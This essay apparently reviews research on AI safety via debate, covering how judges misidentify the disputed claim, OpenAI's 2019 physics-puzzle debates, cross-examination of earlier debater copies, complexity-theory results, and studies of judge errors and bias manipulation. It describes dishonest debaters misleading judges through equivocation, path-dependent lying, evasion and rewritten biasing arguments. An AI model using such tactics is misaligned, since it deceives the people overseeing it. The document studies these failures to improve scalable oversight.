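In the American debate series Intelligence Squared, the audience votes before and after each debate, and the side that gains more votes wins. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, analysed the transcripts of 108 of these debates. They looked for words that one side introduced during the open discussion and the other side then used at least twice. The winners took up more of their opponents' words than the losers did. A simple statistical model using this and similar measures picked the winner up to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

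One side can repeat the other's word without answering its point, though. Three readers checked 50 of the shared words in context and found that the second side was challenging the first side's point in 26 cases and supporting it in 7. Four cases were unclear. In the remaining 13, the word referred to different ideas in different places, so a judge who took a shared word as proof of a shared topic would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. This doesn't prove that anyone was confused in those 13 cases, since people can use a common word for two purposes.

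Even a direct challenge can change which claim is in dispute. In a debate on whether millennials "don't stand a chance", one side said that millennials volunteer more than any other generation. The other side replied that they do it for college applications or because their high school requires it, which disputes why millennials volunteer rather than how much. The side that made this reply won the debate, gaining 20% of the vote to its opponents' 5%. But an audience vote measures persuasion rather than truth, and nobody knows how much the reply contributed to the result.

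Sometimes both sides address the same point and still misidentify their disagreement. In *Change My View*, Freeborn (2026) models people who hold many connected beliefs and shows that the same evidence can rationally drive them further apart if their background assumptions differ. On this account, persuading someone means first bringing those assumptions closer together. Freeborn finds support for this in 3,051 debates from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post their views and invite others to change them. Debaters who argue only about the evidence may therefore miss what divides them.

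### An easier question

Inattention could explain many of these mistakes. The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2002) described another possible cause, **attribute substitution**, in which someone asked a hard question answers an easier one without realising it. One of their examples comes from Strack, Martin and Schwarz, who asked students how happy they were with their lives and how often they went on dates. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but strongly related when the dating question came first. Students who had just thought about their love lives seem to have used them to answer the harder question about happiness.

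According to Kahneman and Frederick, people answer a related question in place of the real one when the answer to the real question doesn't come readily to mind, the answer to the related one does, and they don't notice the switch. A judge deciding whether AI will make jobs worse is in this position because job quality has many parts and no agreed measure, while a figure for the number of jobs is easy to grasp and remember.

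Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, likewise attribute the success of straw men to mental shortcuts. They distinguish understanding an argument from evaluating it, and they think the shortcuts cause errors in understanding. If they are right, a judge can weigh the evidence carefully and still reach the wrong verdict by weighing it against the wrong claim.

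An experiment could distinguish substitution from inattention. Suppose judges read debates on the motion "AI will make jobs worse", and the experimenter separately varies the strength of the evidence on job quality and on the number of jobs. Inattentive judges should respond weakly to both, while judges who substitute the question of how many jobs there will be for the question of how good they will be should respond strongly to evidence about the number of jobs, even though the motion doesn't mention it.

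This result alone would not prove substitution, because two other kinds of judge would respond the same way. One understands "worse jobs" to include fewer jobs, and the other believes job losses make jobs worse. The experimenter would also have to ask the judges what they took the motion to mean and how they got from the evidence to their verdict.

| Source of the mistake | Effect of evidence about the number of jobs | What the judge says when asked | What should help |
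|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Weak, as is the effect of evidence about quality | Has trouble recalling the arguments | More time, or pay for accuracy |
| Attribute substitution | Strong | States the motion correctly but can't justify using this evidence | Asking for a separate verdict on each claim |
| A different concept | Strong | Says the motion covers the number of jobs | Defining the motion |
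| A belief that links the two claims | Strong | States the motion correctly and explains the link | Debating the link |

The evidence is mixed on whether inattention explains these misreadings. In the study by Bizer and his co-authors, straw men persuaded participants only when they had little at stake, which suggests that they weren't paying close attention. The interviews by Seremeta and colleagues are harder to explain by inattention, because the volunteers usually failed to mention the distortion even when seeing an exchange for the third time. None of these experimenters varied the evidence for a neighbouring claim, so it remains a plausible guess that attribute substitution occurs in debate judges.

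### A judge with money at stake and a transcript

Marti, Schumann and Younis paid their participants for taking part, not for being right, and the participants in the study by Seremeta and colleagues were volunteers. A judge who earns more for correct verdicts would presumably read more carefully. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found that people who expected to discuss a topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, whether or not the speaker was likable. People who expected to discuss something else responded to the speaker's likability. But people can be persuaded by the number of arguments without checking whether each one bears on the question. Pay also does little to help judges catch a mistake they don't suspect, and the participants in the finch experiment had no idea how few people agreed with them.

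A transcript should help more, because it lets a judge compare a reply with what the opponent actually said. Stevens (2021) points out in *Fooling the Victim* that a reply attacking a straw man may contain nothing wrong in itself, and that the fault appears only when someone makes that comparison. The volunteers in the rating task could make it too, since they had both arguments on the screen and unlimited time. But they had only two short arguments to compare, whereas the Intelligence Squared debates averaged almost 13,000 words.

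These studies also can't show how often people reach a wrong verdict because they missed a change of claim, since they measured ratings, preferences and votes on questions with no known correct answer. The judge that debate requires is more like the forecasters who spent eight weeks on their disagreement about AI risk, or the people who judged AI debates on questions with known answers.

A debate also gives the misrepresented side a chance to object. In the straw man experiments, the exchange ended with the distortion, so Barbara never got to say that she hadn't been talking about greed. Alice can correct Bob, but she has to notice the distortion herself and then spend part of her next turn restating her claim instead of defending it. Stevens considers whether the victim of a straw man can fall for it too. If Alice did, she would defend a claim she never made.

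## Winning by shifting between two meanings, and cross-examination as the answer

When Bob distorts what Alice said, she can quote herself. She has a harder time responding when he changes the meaning of his own words partway through, because he can insist he meant that all along. In the second half of 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried to get debate working with people in place of AI systems, and they saw honest debaters lose this way.

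### Debating physics puzzles

The main researchers were Elizabeth Barnes, Long Ouyang, and two of the people who had proposed debate in 2018, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. *Writeup* describes a contest between two debaters who understood a question well, in front of a judge who didn't. One debater argued honestly throughout for the correct answer, while the other tried to win with a clearly worse one.

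The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water. When it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same.) The team wanted questions with one clear answer that debaters reliably got right and attentive judges often got wrong. Several promising questions turned out to be underspecified, so that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. The team discovered this only when they tried to write the dishonest argument.

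The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. At first, they had planned only to compare the accuracy of judges who read a debate with that of judges who had read nothing or only a single explanation. Debaters wrote free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and workers hired online were to judge the transcripts. But the workers rushed, so the team switched to very capable and motivated judges, who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The debates still didn't work reliably. In theory, honesty has a built-in advantage, and the team wanted to see it clearly. A small statistical edge over a baseline would not have convinced them.

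The theory assumes that the honest debater can find the flaw in the other side's argument and focus the debate on it. In free-text debates, the dishonest debater often avoided this. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and then posed a new question. Judges struggled to track which objections each side had answered, and the debaters tended to repeat the most compelling part of their case in slightly different words.

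The dishonest debater sometimes won without saying anything false, by breaking the problem down in the wrong way and then making claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. Suppose Bob argues that AI will not be bad for workers by going through the economy one occupation at a time and showing that the number of jobs in each will hold up. All his figures may be right, but his breakdown leaves out job quality. If Alice spends her turns attacking his figures, she accepts the breakdown and loses. Barnes and colleagues found that the honest side did worse when it could only attack the other side's argument than when it made the constructive case itself. They therefore had both debaters write their own arguments at the same time and then attack each other's, and they allowed objections to an argument's overall structure as well as to particular claims.

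To stop the evasion, they also made the debates narrower. Each round focused on one disputed claim from the round before, and the verdict depended on the last round. This made it harder to change the subject, but a dishonest debater who had to defend one specific claim could still choose what the claim meant. Debaters had only 250 characters, or about forty words, for a claim and all its support, which made it hard to be precise about an unfamiliar concept. Isolating a claim also removes much of the context that helps readers interpret it.

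### An argument that is never wrong in the place you look

The trick has a simple form. Bob wants the judge to believe Y, which is false, and argues:

1. X is true.
2. If X is true, then Y is true.

The sentence X has two reasonable readings. If it means X1, step 1 is true but step 2 fails, because X1 doesn't imply Y. If it means X2, step 2 is true but step 1 fails, because X2 is false. This is equivocation, which means using one expression in two senses when no single sense makes every step true.

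Barnes and colleagues saw this in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

An example with round numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose the tub is full to the brim and the ice weighs 900 grams, with a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres. The air bubble takes up another 200 cubic centimetres below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 900 cubic centimetres both before and after the air escapes. When water replaces the air, the ice floats lower, with 200 more cubic centimetres of it underwater.

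| Volume below the waterline (cm³) | Before the air escapes | After the air escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 700 | 900 |
| Air | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 900 | 900 |

If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement increases, but the water doesn't spill because the ice has only filled space that the air used to occupy. If it means the ice and the air together, the water would spill if its displacement increased, but it doesn't increase. When Alice denies that the displacement increases, Bob says he meant the ice, and when she denies that the water spills, he says he meant the whole iceberg.

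Other expressions besides "the iceberg" are also unclear. "Displacement" might mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the larger volume of water that the weight of the ice pushes aside, and it might also include the air the iceberg displaces. "Weight" might mean the pull of gravity or the slightly smaller downward force left after subtracting the buoyancy of the surrounding air. Whether a statement about "the displacement due to the iceberg" is correct can depend on any of these choices.

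The same form of argument works on other subjects. A debater might argue that AI will reduce the amount of work, and that when the amount of work falls, people lose their jobs. The debater can then say that "work" means hours if the opponent attacks the first step, and paid positions if the opponent attacks the second.

A closely related manoeuvre is the **motte-and-bailey**, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold claim once the challenge has passed. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named it after a type of medieval castle, where people lived in an open courtyard, the bailey, and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. The iceberg argument fits the pattern well. Its bold claim is that the total displacement increases, and its modest claim is that the ice's displacement increases.

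Bob's trick is harder to catch, though, because he doesn't have to retreat in public. When a speaker makes a bold claim and then defends only a modest one, listeners can compare the two. In a debate that narrows to one disputed step, Bob defends only the step Alice attacked, using whichever meaning suits it, and the judge may never see him use the other.

### Why Alice can't just ask what he meant

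If X had only two readings, Alice could ask Bob which one he meant before deciding which step to attack. But the judge has time to read only a little text, the question and answer use up some of it, and the answer may contain words that need explaining too. Ten expressions with two readings each allow 1,024 combinations. If the debaters can't make X precise within the judge's limit, at least two readings will remain, and Bob can still choose between them after seeing Alice's challenge.

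Alice could instead explain the trick by pointing out that Bob's original argument needed the total displacement to increase, and that he is now defending only an increase in the displacement of the ice. Barnes and colleagues found that this sometimes worked but wasn't reliable. The judge has to keep two meanings and two steps in mind at once, for a concept they have only just learned. The team considered displacement a fairly easy case and expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts.

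The judge also cannot declare that anybody who makes an ambiguous argument loses. Alice has the same forty words as Bob, so she will say ambiguous things too, however honest she is.

The team also worked out a formal version of the problem, in which a computer runs for an enormous number of steps and has so much memory that the judge could not read a full description of it.

1. Bob makes a false claim about the state of the computer's memory at the end of the run. To support it, he describes the state at the start, in the middle and at the end.
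2. If these descriptions were complete, Alice could challenge whichever half of the run contained a mistake, and the debate would narrow to a single step, as it does when counting primes.
3. Bob's description of the middle state is incomplete, but Alice can still manage in the first round. One particular middle state follows from the true starting state, and a different one would lead to Bob's false ending. They differ in at least one bit, so she asks him for that bit and challenges the half that his answer makes false.
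4. After another round or two, the descriptions of all three states are incomplete. A vast number of possible middle states follow from something that fits Bob's description of the start, and a vast number lead to something that fits his description of the end. No state may do both, but Alice can't establish this with any manageable number of questions, so she doesn't know which half to challenge.

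### Questioning somebody who doesn't know what comes next

The team's solution was **cross-examination**, in which a debater questions an earlier copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate continued. Alice picks something Bob wrote and asks a question about it in at most 200 characters. A copy of Bob from just after he wrote it answers, also in at most 200 characters. This exchange happens outside the main debate, and the judge reads only what Alice chooses to quote, so Alice can investigate at length without using up the judge's time.

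Language models, unlike people, are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that a developer can run several copies of the same model or, using less compute, query one model with the earlier debate messages removed from its input.

In the iceberg debate, Alice asks the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the ice, and her next step depends on the answer.

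- *Only the ice.* She accepts that this increases and attacks the step from there to the water spilling over.
- *Ice and air.* She attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the air doesn't sink lower in the water but escapes.
- *Sometimes one and sometimes the other.* She shows the judge the conflicting answers.
- *Neither, or no clear answer.* She rephrases the question to meet the copy's objection. If it still won't answer, she quotes it to show that Bob is being evasive.

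The method depends on the copy not knowing which step Alice has attacked. Bob, in the middle of the debate, does know, so he can choose the meaning that suits his defense. Because the copy can't do this, Bob can be consistent with it only by settling on a meaning before he knows which step Alice will attack, and one of his two steps is then false.

Evasion seems to be Bob's most promising way out, and the team's answer to it was less complete. They argued that Bob must eventually say something specific to prove anything. If his copy refuses to say whether a claim is true, Alice can quote the refusal when Bob later tries to rely on that claim. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a more ambitious possibility, in which debaters also have tools for examining each other's internal workings, including those of earlier copies. These tools might expose a copy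 that dodged every question, but they would have to be far better at reading a model's reasoning than those the team had in 2019.

The rules let Alice ask copies of Bob the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show, which helps her if Bob keeps changing his meaning. If each copy independently has at least an even chance of contradicting what Bob now says, ten questions will produce at least one contradiction more than 99.9% of the time. But Bob can question copies of Alice too. If an honest debater misunderstands a question or words an answer badly 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one bad answer about 40% of the time. A judge should therefore see how many times a debater asked a question and how often each answer came up.

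### From PSPACE to NEXP

Suppose a short rule describes a map with an astronomical number of countries. Bob claims that three colours are enough to colour it so that no two neighbours match. He is wrong, but a complete colouring would be too long for anyone to read and check. In an ordinary debate, Alice can name two neighbouring countries and ask Bob for their colours. Whichever pair she names, he can give two different colours, because he makes them up after hearing the question.

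*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes this kind of cheating as path-dependent lying, in which a debater claims that a proposition is true or false depending on how the debate goes.

In cross-examination, Alice asks one copy of Bob about one country and another copy about its neighbour. If the copies all use the same colouring, some pair of neighbours must have the same colour, and she asks about that pair. Otherwise, she can find a country that different copies colour differently. An honest debater whose map could be coloured would avoid both problems if all the copies used the same colouring. They could choose it without communicating, for example by always taking the first in alphabetical order.

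Problems like this belong to **NEXP**, the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked by a computer in time that grows exponentially with the size of the question. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which contains all of PSPACE and probably much more. The judge is no more powerful than before, but the copies force a debater to commit to an enormous solution that nobody writes down, and the judge needs to see only the small part that contains the mistake.

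The same approach solves the problem of the long computation. Suppose Bob has a definite value in mind for each bit of memory at each moment, and his copies give that value more than half the time. Then Alice can proceed as if he had written out every state in full. She halves the run repeatedly until they disagree about a single step. If Bob then stands by the values his copies give, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If he changes one of them, Alice questions copies of him as he was at the start of the debate until one contradicts him.

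This result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues drop that assumption for the honest side, and their theorems show more directly why cross-examination helps a judge with little time. Suppose a computation takes T steps and uses S memory, and its longest question for a human has length l. Their judge needs time proportional to S log T without cross-examination and l log T with it, so memory no longer matters. One debater writes out the whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that place. In both versions, the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is, and an honest debater needs little more effort than the computation itself takes.

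*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses cross-examination to study how much of a debate the judge must read. The number of bits read grows at most logarithmically with the size of the circuit that computes the answer, so going from a million components to a trillion only doubles the limit.

It is not obvious what such results imply for real models, and readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post that ranks safety proposals by the problems they could solve under perfect play, argued about this at length. One objected that nobody can build a machine that plays perfectly at problems this hard, so a proof about perfect players doesn't establish that the models people train will be safe. Another replied that it is still useful to know what the rules would reward under perfect play, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it would provably find the best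 strategy with unlimited resources. The reply reasonably supports using the proofs to choose between sets of rules, but developers can't use them to estimate how often a judge will be right.

The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover only reasoning that a person could check in full, given enough time. They assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. For example, if people disagree about whether a study has "a clear methodological flaw", a debater must estimate what proportion would say it does, and loses if the estimate is too far off. This prevents a debater from choosing a convenient meaning for the phrase. But an estimate of 75% could mean that most people see a flaw, or that most people understand "flaw" in a way that makes the answer yes.

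### Playing the game with people

Because the OpenAI team couldn't copy their human debaters, they devised two games that were meant to create similar incentives.

In the simpler one, if Bob answers a question about an earlier statement differently from how Alice expected, the debate returns to the round in which he made the statement. Bob confirms what he meant, and they replay the debate from there, with Alice free to make different moves. Once they finish a debate without going back, each has correctly predicted all the answers that mattered, which is as good as having had them in writing from the start. But a debater who was about to lose could keep going back forever, so the game works only if both players act in good faith.

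The other game is played in teams of two and gives people a reason to cooperate. Alice and Bob debate while their partners are out of the room. As they debate, they write notes about what they mean, which both of them can read but the judge can't. If Alice thinks Bob has changed his meaning to suit the moment, she challenges him. Bob's partner comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the challenged statement, and answers the question Bob was answering. Alice's partner then reads everything, sees both answers, and guesses which came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins. Bob's best protection is to write clear notes early and stick to them.

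The team had not tested this game, and a reader soon found a problem. Alice's partner has a 50% chance of guessing correctly even if the two answers are equally good, so a side that expects to lose should challenge at once, even if a wrong guess means losing the debate. Another reader agreed that this was a fatal flaw and suggested asking yes-or-no questions instead, with Bob losing outright if he and his partner disagree. But then Alice could ask a question so obscure that an honest pair would probably disagree about it, and a dishonest pair could agree to answer "yes" to everything.

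### What might still go wrong

Barnes and colleagues write that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", though they also list several reasons for doubt. They support the claim with worked examples and don't compare judges' accuracy with and without cross-examination.

They suspected that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method, or that a dishonest debater might use it to create confusion and force a draw. They also worried about obfuscated arguments, since cross-examination doesn't help a debater who can't find the flaw. The Google DeepMind report also lists obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem.

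Training might also be unstable. Each debater has to agree with its own copies while remaining unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs, in which all four players are identical and partners lose unless they make the same move. Anything that lets partners coordinate also lets their opponents predict them. The researchers thought the game had no equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player would gain by switching), so models trained on it might never settle on a strategy.

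Another possible problem is that judges were instructed to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so evidence of a lie would be enough to decide the debate. This works if honest play is already common. Early in training, both debaters may be dishonest, and the verdict may not favour the one who lies less. A reader suggested that it usually would, because the more blatant liar is likely to be caught first. The reader added that a debater who is about to be caught will start arguing that the point is irrelevant.

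Another reader questioned whether Alice can know what Bob's copies will say. Two identical people working on separate puzzles would each concentrate on their own and learn little about the other's. One suggestion was to build both debaters on a single model, so that they share its internal processing as well as its training. Nobody in the discussion was sure this would be enough.

A more basic limit is that cross-examination can't settle which claim the motion makes. It catches a debater who shifts between meanings, but not two debaters who each stick to a different one. If Alice's copies always say that "bad for workers" refers to job quality and Bob's always say that it refers to the number of jobs, neither debater has contradicted themselves. Their answers could still show the judge that there are two claims to decide, but the judge has to decide which one the motion is about. Commenting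 on a different proposal, a member of the team explained that they defined a question by how its writer would have answered queries about its meaning at the time of writing. The team member was fairly comfortable with this for questions that debaters wrote during a debate, but less sure about the opening question, which depends on how the human who asked it would clarify it.

### Nobody seems to have tested it on language models

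No published experiment appears to have compared a judge's accuracy with and without cross-examination in debates between language models. This is surprising, since removing later messages from a model's input is an easy way to recreate an earlier copy of a debater for questioning. Carro and colleagues, in their 2026 debates before a single judge, told each debater to stay consistent with its assigned statement for three rounds, but the instructions gave the opponent no way to question an earlier copy to check whether it had.

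*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, written by a former competitive debater in May 2026, proposes that AI debates borrow cross-examination from American policy debate, where the other team asks questions for three minutes after each opening speech. The writer then discovered the OpenAI work and suggested revisiting it with today's more capable models. An important difference from OpenAI's procedure is that a student in a policy debate remembers everything and can tailor an answer to the current state of the debate. But the questions come right after the speech, before the other team replies, so the student must at least choose a meaning before knowing exactly how the other side will attack.

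Researchers who work on AI debate were sceptical about copying human formats, replying that competitive debating teaches more about how debate goes wrong than about how to make it work, since the pressure to win leads debaters to speak very fast and use whatever phrases judges reward. One added that human debaters have to present their whole case in their opening speeches, whereas the theory of AI debate is largely about arguments too long for anyone to present in full. These are reasons to be careful with cross-examination as used in policy debate, but they don't count against questioning an earlier copy of a debater, which the OpenAI team designed for long arguments.

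A useful test would give debaters arguments that depend on an ambiguous term and let the opponent question either an earlier copy of the debater or the current one. Both conditions would have the same number of questions and the same limit on what the judge reads. If judges did equally well in both, the benefit would come from asking for clarification, not from the copy's ignorance.

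## What AI debate experiments show about judges deciding the wrong question

Most debate experiments report only how often the judge picked the right answer. A few teams also read the transcripts of debates the judge got wrong and recorded what had happened. Their samples are small and each team chose its own categories, but the teams did find judges deciding the wrong question.

### Twelve wrong answers on TruthfulQA

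In 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of their model judges, had chosen the wrong answer. Half of the debates used questions from TruthfulQA, a test designed to elicit popular falsehoods from language models. The other half used questions from PrOntoQA, a set of artificial logic exercises about what follows from statements such as "Fae is a cat."

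| What went wrong | TruthfulQA | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater's reading prevailed | 6 | 0 |
| The dishonest debater drew the judge to only part of the question | 2 | 0 |
| The honest debater argued badly | 2 | 1 |
| The judge made a logical error | 1 | 11 |
| The judge needed outside information | 1 | 0 |

An ambiguous question can mislead a judge. In an invented example, two debaters argue about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from space. One says no, because nobody could see it with the naked eye from the Moon. The other says yes, because a camera in low orbit can photograph it. Both are right, but the judge still has to choose one of them. In 8 of the 12 TruthfulQA cases, the judge decided something other than the intended question, if the two errors about part of a question also count.

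Twelve errors are too few for a reliable percentage. Even if they were a random sample of the judge's errors on TruthfulQA, the true share due to ambiguity could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 79%. We also can't use them to estimate how often the judge misread questions overall, because Kenton and colleagues analysed only debates that ended in a wrong verdict.

In the logic exercises, by contrast, the wording left little room for dispute. Nearly all the errors were mistakes in the judge's own reasoning, often made after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. Models have become much better at logic since Gemini 1.5 Pro, so such mistakes should now be rarer. Better reasoning helps less with an ambiguous question, because the judge doesn't know what the question's author meant. More capable debaters might make the problem worse by finding more readings that favor their side.

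"Dishonest" here means only that a debater argued for the answer the test marks as wrong. If the question is ambiguous, that debater may never say anything false, because the natural way to defend an assigned answer is to look for a sense in which it is true.

### Debaters who don't answer each other

Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about science fiction stories, and labelled each wrong verdict with one or more causes. One label, "lack of clash", meant that the honest debater did not respond to the other side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used many of the same labels in a study where language models debated the same kind of question before 21 human judges.

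Both teams' percentages are shares of the wrong verdicts, not of all verdicts. Michael and colleagues' percentages are consistent with 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. Khan and colleagues report 161 wrong verdicts out of 953, and their percentages are consistent with a split of 57 and 104. The counts below are calculated from those totals.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues, debates | Michael and colleagues, consultancies | Khan and colleagues, debates | Khan and colleagues, consultancies |
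|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of clash | 5 (21%) | 0 | 15 (26%) | Not applicable |
| Inattentive judge | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) | 14 (25%) | 11 (11%) |
| Confusing debate | 1 (4%) | 1 (4%) | 5 (9%) | 1 (1%) |
| Judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) | No such label | No such label |
| Question hinged on slight differences in meaning | 2 (8%) | 0 | No such label | No such label |

One verdict can have several labels, so adding up the rows could count it more than once. In Michael and colleagues' debates, between 5 and 11 of the 24 wrong verdicts had at least one of three labels (lack of clash, misreading, or slight differences in meaning), depending on how much the labels overlap.

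Khan and colleagues' judges got 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies wrong, so inattention contributed to a wrong verdict in about 3% of all debates and 2.4% of all consultancies. With so small a difference, the second row is not good evidence that debate makes judges less attentive. Confusion was rare in both, at about 1% of debates and 0.2% of consultancies.

Lack of clash is harder to interpret. Two debaters may fail to engage because they are defending different claims, as Alice and Bob did, or because one of them overlooked a point. Khan and colleagues also applied the label when the honest debater responded, but inadequately. Neither team separated debaters who answered the wrong claim from those who answered the right one badly. The problem seems to have been worse for the language models of the time than for people. On a five-point scale of how well debaters engaged with their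 opponents' arguments, Michael and colleagues' judges gave people an average of 2.5 and GPT-4 an average of 1.6.

A judge who suspects that the debaters are talking past each other could ask them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who could question the debaters after each round were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. This is weak evidence against asking, though, because the team had kept only debate questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous, so there was little about them to clear up. This selection also helps explain why their list of causes has no entry for a misread question.

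### Two statements that can both be true

Debaters sometimes fail to clash because the answers they defend are compatible. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological topics, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair concerns American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and later changed its priorities because the idea wasn't viable. These statements don't conflict, because a government could do both.

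In another pair, the US Army and the University of Hawai'i are working either on bioprinting to treat injured soldiers or on 3D printing to make more military equipment. Again, both projects could exist. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no subject experts checked the statements.

These debaters have something to disagree about because they must each keep to a general stance. Each topic has a broader pair of statements, in this case that people have developed supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. The debater defending the research programme must argue throughout as if no such aircraft existed. Without that rule, both debaters could admit that supersonic airliners flew, and the judge would be choosing between two descriptions of the same history.

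But the rule also moves the disagreement from the specific statement to the general one. A judge who decides that supersonic aircraft exist can pick the right statement about American policy without learning anything about American policy. One of the team's results fits this explanation. Some judges read a debate about one subtopic and then answered a question about a different subtopic within the same topic, and 58.4% of them were right. Almost the same share, 57.6%, were right among judges who answered the question their debate was about.

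Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefits of debate carry over to related questions, but it could also mean that both groups were really deciding the general question. The difference between the groups is too uncertain to tell which explanation is right, since the data are compatible with a gap anywhere from about 15 points one way to 13 the other. Every debate and consultancy followed the stance rule, so the experiment can't show how much the rule contributed.

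Carro and colleagues divided their 507 participants among five conditions. The percentages for ordinary debates are consistent with 92 judges. Pooling several people's verdicts and weighting them by confidence worked better than relying on single judges, and the share of groups that were right rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate among themselves afterwards brought no further improvement. The weakest model judges did badly, and Gemma-3-4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

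In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a single claim about COVID-19 was true or false, so they couldn't both be right unless they understood the claim differently. The accuracy of the 68 human judges rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

Even then, a judge can replace the claim with a similar one. One example from Rahman and colleagues is the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical masks at blocking bacterial and viral aerosols. Someone who believes that masks protect against COVID-19 may reject this, although the two beliefs are compatible. Among judges with mainstream views about the pandemic, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debates but fell from 63.4% to 56.0% after consultancies. Hearing an opponent evidently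 protected them from a misleading adviser. We can't tell from these figures whether the judges' remaining mistakes came from the evidence or from misreading the claim.

### Arguments written to mislead

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tried to mislead judges. Language models wrote debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers then had one side's arguments rewritten to exploit one of four weaknesses: giving too much weight to whatever comes first, preferring longer arguments, being impressed by jargon and overlooking fallacies. This produced 64 altered debates to compare with the four originals. Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

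To measure the effect, Liu and colleagues modelled the probability that a judge chooses side A as

P(A) = σ(α + βX),

where X is 1 if side A uses the biasing style, −1 if side B does and 0 if neither does. The function σ turns any number into a probability, α reflects how strong side A is without any manipulation, and β is the effect of the style. They then calculated the average shift towards the side using it:

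Δ = ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)].

Across all four styles, Δ was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. If the two sides were otherwise evenly matched, a side would win 58.6% of verdicts when it used the style and 41.4% when its opponent did. The shift occurred whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

The fallacy condition is the most relevant to claim conflation because it included straw men. Its estimated effect was 7.1 points, but the confidence interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so it wasn't statistically significant by itself. Straw men were only one of seven fallacies, which also included false dilemmas and hasty generalisations, and there is no separate estimate for them. The result is therefore compatible with Younis's finding that distorting an opponent's case makes people trust the speaker less but doesn't change which side they choose.

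Liu and colleagues showed each altered debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. Because of this selection, the 8.6 points are weak evidence of how much ordinary rhetoric sways people. They are more relevant to training, where debaters would face similar but much heavier selection for whatever moves a judge.

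After giving their verdicts, 242 participants explained their reasoning. Those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. One possible reason is that motive and opportunity are easy to mistake for guilt. An innocent suspect can have both, so a debater who proves that the suspect had a motive has not proved guilt. But participants chose what to concentrate on, and physical evidence may have been more prominent in the easier stories.

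People who spotted the manipulation seemed better at resisting it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants said which side they thought was biased after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to find bias in a side they have already rejected.

### Judges that stop checking

Elasky and colleagues found that some model judges do less of their own checking when a critic joins the discussion. Each judge had to decide whether a proposed solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. The team reviewed the judges' written reasoning to see whether they had worked through the solution themselves.

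The judge gpt-oss-20B checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts, depending on the format, when it heard only from the model proposing the solution, but in only 16–31% when a critic was also present. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Both judges tended to treat the critic's disagreement as testimony. The three stronger judges checked the solution in 78–100% of their correct verdicts in every format.

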